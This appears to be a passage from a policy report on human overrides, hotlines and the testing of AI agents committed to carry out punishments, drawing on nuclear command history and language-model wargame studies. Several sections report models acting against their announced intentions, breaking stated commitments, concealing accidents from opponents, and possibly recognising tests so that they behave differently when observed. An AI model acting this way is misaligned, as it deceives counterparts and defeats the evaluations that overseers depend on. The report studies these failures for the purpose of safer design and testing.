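Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

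In the five easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail to identify the aircraft. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the estimated chance that a participant would switch to its answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The groups still differed in how they took advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but they could not show that West Point's training caused the difference.

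Both percentages probably understate how often wrong advice misleads someone who starts with the right answer. They appear to include participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

A similar problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44–45% of rounds. Four of the nine versions of each round used AI advice, so 236 cadets should have seen about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The calculation uses 516, which suggests that it includes rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI. The figure therefore does not reliably measure how often people overrule correct AI advice.

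Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets place their trust sensibly. But in the experiment, advisers with this label were no more accurate than the others. Operators may be less likely to stop an agent if its owner tells them it has passed extensive tests, even when the tests did not cover the situation they face.

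### Why a person in the loop may not stop a mistake

The West Point participants answered before they saw the machine's answer, but an operator with an override usually sees the alarm first, which makes independent judgement harder. The experiment also couldn't measure failures to act when a system gives no warning, so its 8.3% figure is not an estimate of how often a trained operator would fail to stop a mistaken punishment.

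A more reliable trigger can make its operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred more often to automation that was consistently highly accurate than to automation whose accuracy varied. An agent that misfires once in 50 years may have several generations of operators who never see it make a mistake.

It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs their authorisation to attack a target, and "on the loop" if they can intervene but the weapon doesn't need their approval. Suppose an operator fails to respond to one alarm in five and judges the rest correctly. A fifth of real transgressions will go unpunished if the operator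 is in the loop, while a fifth of false alarms will lead to punishment if the operator is on the loop.

In Yarynich's account, Perimeter's duty officers were in the loop, since nothing would happen unless they acted. But they would have been alone in a bunker with sensors indicating that their country had been destroyed, and Thompson points out that soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, Yarynich said he didn't know.

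Designers sometimes remove the independent evidence that an operator would need. Ryabikhin writes that the Soviet early-warning satellite system was originally going to include a visual channel to help an operator assess a possible attack. The developers later dropped it, arguing that leading professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. Their concern was reasonable, but they overlooked the possibility of errors that the professionals had not foreseen, such as when Petrov's system reported sunlit clouds as missiles.

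An operator is more likely to catch a mistake if they check evidence from a separate source and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. This takes time, so the designer needs to build in a pause. If it takes 20 minutes to check a server log, a one-minute override window is too short, however well the operator has been trained.

### Hotlines between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct link for emergencies, which carried written messages by teleprinter.

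The link proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *USS Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. American diplomatic records show that President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces following the American fleet could check whether this was true.

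The hotline has a much weaker record with false alarms. During the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors by checking their own sensors, which was faster than asking Moscow. Moscow would also have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one. Thompson calls the hotline's overall effect unclear.

He also describes how an attacker could abuse it. In the 1970s, an American defence official imagined a Soviet leader who orders a small nuclear strike, then calls Washington to blame a renegade and promises a complete lockdown if the United States doesn't respond. If American leaders believed him, he would get away with the attack, but if they disbelieved such a call after a real accident, the result could be war.

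Hotline calls are more useful when they include evidence that the other side can check. Suppose half of A's alarms are real. B denies attacking whether or not it did, so a denial alone leaves the chance of a real attack at 50%. Now suppose B can send signed server logs, which it could produce 90% of the time if innocent and fake 10% of the time if guilty. Receiving the logs lowers the chance of a real attack to 10%, and not receiving them raises it to 90%. B may still refuse to send them if they would reveal a security weakness.

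AI agents may also act too fast for people to use a hotline. Two companies could let their agents exchange signed logs automatically and hold back any punishment until the exchange is complete. Each agent would then need a program to judge the logs, and a rival could try to fool that program.

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for AI incidents. The United States announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November. As of early October, the channel is too new to have been tested in a crisis.

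A hotline's usefulness will depend partly on who can act on a message. If a private company's agent attacks a Chinese network, an American official may need to find the company, persuade it that the report is true and get it to stop the agent. A government could speed this up by requiring companies with powerful agents to keep someone on duty who can stop them immediately.

### Rules on human control of nuclear weapons

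Nuclear-armed states have made several promises to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, a former official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he suggested the idea in 2021, some Pentagon staff found it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make such decisions.

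In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former official, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but that it showed a shared intention because both governments published the same sentence.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that using AI should not weaken the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed the human-in-the-loop policy in May 2026. Russia said in its own 2026 report that human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field. That is compatible with Perimeter as Yarynich described it, but not with the automatic version Korobushin described.

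The differences in wording matter for a system like Lowther and McGiffin's proposed "dead hand", in which the president chooses responses in advance and software selects one during an attack. Supporters could claim that it satisfies the US–China statement, because a human made the decision beforehand. The automatic mode would be much harder to reconcile with section 1638, which also requires human action when the decision is carried out.

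None of these statements bans AI from warning systems. McGuire says AI will be hugely beneficial there and that the limit should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful human control if leaders relied on AI assessments. A president who has five minutes to decide and sees only an AI's summary may approve a launch without being able to tell whether the alarm is real.

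The Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent fail-safe reviews that look for ways nuclear weapons could be used accidentally or without authorisation. It warns that these reviews can no longer assume that systems behave as designed or that testing can adequately validate them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

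Progress towards such safeguards has been slow. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia objects to using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

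A useful definition would specify how many minutes the decision-maker must have, which independent sources they must see and who can cancel an order. It would also be useful for agents that control money or computer networks, which these nuclear statements do not cover.

### Does a known override weaken the threat?

An override gives the target reason to hope that someone who would be harmed by carrying out the punishment will stop it, even after a real transgression. The designer can reduce this problem by giving the override to someone who wouldn't be harmed and whose only job is to decide whether a transgression occurred.

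How much deterrence an override removes depends on the size of the punishment. In the running example, as with escape clauses, a target that could gain 60 is no longer deterred once the operator stops more than about 36% of justified punishments. If the target would lose 10,000 instead of 100 when punished, the threat deters even when the operator stops 99% of justified punishments, because the target would still lose 95 on average.

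An override therefore weakens deterrence least when the threat is most destructive, which is also when a mistake does the most harm. An attacker who knew about Perimeter's officers would have had good reason to hold back if he thought there was even a small chance they would launch. This assumes that the target weighs small risks of enormous losses carefully, which a reckless leader might not do.

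The survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that human control does little to weaken deterrence, since automation did not widen the deterrence margin for the public or for MPs. Human control could weaken deterrence more when the alternative is a truly irrevocable threat, which the surveys did not test.

Opponents can attack the channel itself. The target will try to escape punishment by forging a stop order or persuading the operator that a real attack is a false alarm. A third party that wants the agent to punish an innocent target will fake an attack and then block genuine stop orders. Digital signatures make stop orders harder to forge, and a second, separate link makes them harder to block.

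An opponent could also wear the operator down with false alarms. After canceling 50 of them, the operator may cancel the 51st alarm without checking it, even if it is real. The designer can require the operator to check every alarm against an independent source, however many false ones came before it.

When the punishment is small, an override that the other side knows about may weaken deterrence so much that the threat is no longer worth making. The owner can then rely on a strict escape clause that a program checks, or keep the agent flexible. When the punishment is very large, leaving out the override adds little deterrence and removes the last chance to correct a mistake.

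## Testing a committed agent with false triggers and rival commitments

If an agent has no override, its owner can only correct its mistakes before switching it on. Testing therefore has to show how often the agent carries out its threat without cause, what it does when a rival has made an incompatible commitment, whether it can recognise an accident, and whether its escape clause still works when people try to abuse it.

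No published study appears to have tested an irrevocably committed AI agent with false triggers and rival commitments. In the closest experiments, language models chose their own actions in simulated crises and bargaining games.

### Crisis simulations

In an early attempt to study machines and deterrence, the American research organisation RAND ran a wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended wargaming more scenarios and looking for lessons in past cases where autonomous systems attacked friendly or civilian targets.

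Later researchers had language models play the countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is more relevant to the question because its simulation included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and players could act against their announced intentions.

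Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate.

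Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But an opponent that assumed intent would often have been right, because Claude's more severe actions went beyond its announced intention 60–70% of the time, far more often than accidents can explain. Opponents also had no sensor logs or other evidence to check, so the games tested what happens when nobody reports an accident, not whether a model could recognise one from good evidence.

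All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one of the other cases and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into all-out war. Payne nevertheless writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. An assessor can avoid this confusion by separately recording what an agent detected, what it decided and what its equipment did.

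The models also misjudged each other's intentions. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted a purely conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which became one of the two accidental wars.

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27%. Payne counts the rest as failures, even when the opponent carried on as before. But a threat that demands "advance no further" has worked if the opponent stays where it is. It is also unclear how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so the 27% doesn't measure deterrence.

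Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can speed up conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so differences between the models could easily explain the result.

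### Promises that nobody enforces

In a simpler experiment, Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked, and the best outcome for a player was to attack while the other did nothing. Each version of the game had 80 runs:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
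| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

The drop from 65% to 42.5% apparently happened because the models knew they would be able to communicate. The content of the messages can't explain much of it, because players saw each other's messages only from the following round, and almost all the attacks in both versions came in the first round. Players also couldn't deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, since an attack ended the game before the victim could punish anyone in a later round.

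Models often break their promises. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often they did so over ten rounds of several games. Llama broke about 10% of its stated commitments in the "tragedy of the commons", a game about overusing a shared resource, but 98% in a game about diners. In a game about paying for a public good, GPT broke 97% in the first round and 5% in the last. A designer can't assume that a model that keeps its commitments in one setting will keep them in another.

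Telling a language model in its prompt always to carry out its threat may not create a committed agent, because the model may not comply. This is another reason to have a separate program carry out the punishment.

### How far free choices can tell us about committed agents

The models in these experiments could change course at any time, so the results don't show how often an irrevocably committed agent would carry out its threat. The researchers had other aims. Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary that builds on work at his university, argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation.

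The experiments are better evidence about the target of a committed agent than about the agent itself. If the target is a language model that chooses freely, it may misjudge a threat, as Gemini did, or attack first because it fears being attacked.

They also matter if a designer uses a language model to decide whether a transgression has occurred. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models what a state should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. They varied the country and the wording and gave each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

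Part of this variation comes from the setup. The researchers shuffled the options each time and ran the models at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in the answers. A designer could reduce the randomness, but the model would then give the same answer every time, even when it was wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

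### Prompts, stakes and models that notice a test

In Payne's 21 games, no model made a concession, even a symbolic one. But the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and several scenarios came close to instructing the models to escalate. In one, both sides were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could finish preparing its own attack.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a scenario in which one country has all the nuclear weapons, no one can retaliate and launching is the winning move. This works for comparing languages, since only the language changes, but the share of models that launch is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis where launching could be a mistake.

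Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of such wording by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three models then chose a nuclear threat or strike significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, while the other five showed no significant increase. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.

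Time pressure may matter even more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories and often higher stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, an assessor who tests an agent only without time pressure could miss its worst behaviour.

People may be more reckless in a simulated crisis than in a real one because they know nobody will die. A language model learns about both kinds of crisis through its inputs, so a simulation can be a good test if the model cannot distinguish it from a real crisis. If it can, it may act more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because nothing is at stake.

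How a task is presented can change what models are willing to do. While preparing *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the researchers found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Payne does not examine whether his models recognised that they were being tested.

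A handwritten rule cannot distinguish a test from live operation, but a learned detector can react to differences between test data and live data even if nobody intended it to. For example, if simulated radar echoes have less noise than real ones, the detector may make fewer mistakes in the laboratory than in service.

### Why 300 clean trials are not enough

Suppose an assessor runs 300 independent trials in which the target has done nothing wrong, and the agent never punishes it. If the agent wrongly punishes the target with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no punishments is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1% per trial.

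An agent that checks its sensors every hour makes 8,760 checks a year. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, it would average about 88 false alarms in that time, and the first would probably come within three days. The sensor described earlier, which misfires in one check out of 10,000, has a 97% chance of passing the 300-trial test but a 58% chance of misfiring within a year of hourly checks.

| Independent trials without a false execution | 95% upper bound per check | Yearly chance at that bound, with hourly checks |
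|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.6% |
| 1,370,000 | 0.00022% | 1.9% |

Meeting the running example's limit takes 156 years without a mistake, or about 1.37 million trials at one check an hour. If the agent makes one mistake, it needs about 2.2 million trials in total, with no second mistake.

A computer can run a million simulated hours quickly, but the trials count only if they are independent and resemble real use. Replaying one quiet month a thousand times, for example, tests the agent only on that month. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues treat each scenario, not each answer, as the unit of analysis. Claude never recommended using a nuclear weapon in their 76 escalation scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of possible crises, Claude might still recommend it in up to 3.9% of new ones.

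Payne's sample is even smaller, at 21 games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in one of them (4.8%). If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 24%.

A few hundred simulated attacks are still enough to estimate *d*, because real attacks are rare and each gives the agent only one chance to miss. False triggers are harder to rule out because every hour without an attack gives the agent another chance to trigger falsely.

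A designer can make testing easier by giving the agent fewer opportunities to strike. If the agent considers striking only after money has actually disappeared, and that happens ten times a year, about 1,560 clean trials would meet the 1.9% limit. But each trial would have to be a convincing case of money disappearing for an innocent reason, which is much harder to produce than a quiet hour.

### A test plan for an outside assessor

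An outside assessor could demand the following tests before the owner makes the commitment irrevocable:

1. The owner hands over the finished agent, including its prompts, tools and sensors, and the assessor records a digital fingerprint of every file. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model in a particular setup may behave differently from the base model. If the owner changes anything afterwards, the tests start again.

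2. Before any test begins, the owner and the assessor write down the highest acceptable yearly chance of a false execution and the lowest acceptable chance of punishing a real transgression.

3. The assessor tries every possible input to the handwritten part of the agent. If twelve yes-or-no signals determine whether it strikes, there are only 4,096 combinations, and nobody has to rely on a sample.

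4. The agent runs on live data with its means of punishment disconnected, while the assessor counts the times it would have struck. One clean year on one data feed leaves a 95% upper bound of 95% a year. Twenty independent feeds bring that down to about 14%. This test can expose a bad trigger but can't certify a good one.

5. The assessor writes several hundred different false alarms and keeps them secret from the developers. They should include drills, stray test messages, forged attacks, faults in parts that the sensors share, and conditions missing from the training data. The assessor reports the results separately for each cause, because a good average can hide one fault that fools the agent every time.

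6. The agent meets rivals whose commitments the assessor has fixed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* offers a useful method, which is to assign each model a public announcement so that all models face the same situation. In the demand game in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two players who together demand more than 100 tokens both get nothing. The assessor could bind the rival to demand 60 and see whether the agent still commits itself to 60. Another rival should commit while the agent is still verifying that it is free, and another should answer every strike with a new one. An agent that is already irrevocably bound can't pass by giving way, so for that case the assessor records how much damage the clash does.

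7. The assessor stages accidents in matched pairs. In one version, the rival sends genuine evidence that its attack was an accident, and in the other it forges the evidence after a deliberate attack. The wording should vary too. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote test prompts in which the same airline negotiates calmly or with hostility, and a polite apology should not count as evidence. The assessor also causes accidents in the agent itself, to check that a separate program reports them to the rival. None of the models in Payne's games volunteered that information.

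8. An independent team attacks the escape clause, with full knowledge of its text and a reward for every justified punishment it stops or false one it causes. Some members play the owner and plead with the agent, and others cut its connections just before a deadline. If the team stops 30 of 300 justified punishments, the true share for attacks of that kind is probably between 7% and 14%. A real opponent may have more time and money, so the assessor should treat this as a minimum.

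9. The assessor hides some staged incidents in the live data and trains a separate program to tell them from real events. If that program succeeds, the agent may be able to do so as well, and its good results in the other tests may not carry over to real use.

10. The assessor publishes the upper bound on the yearly chance of a false execution, next to the limit agreed at the start and a list of the assumptions behind it, such as independent sensors. An agent whose upper bound is above the limit fails, even if it never made a mistake in testing.
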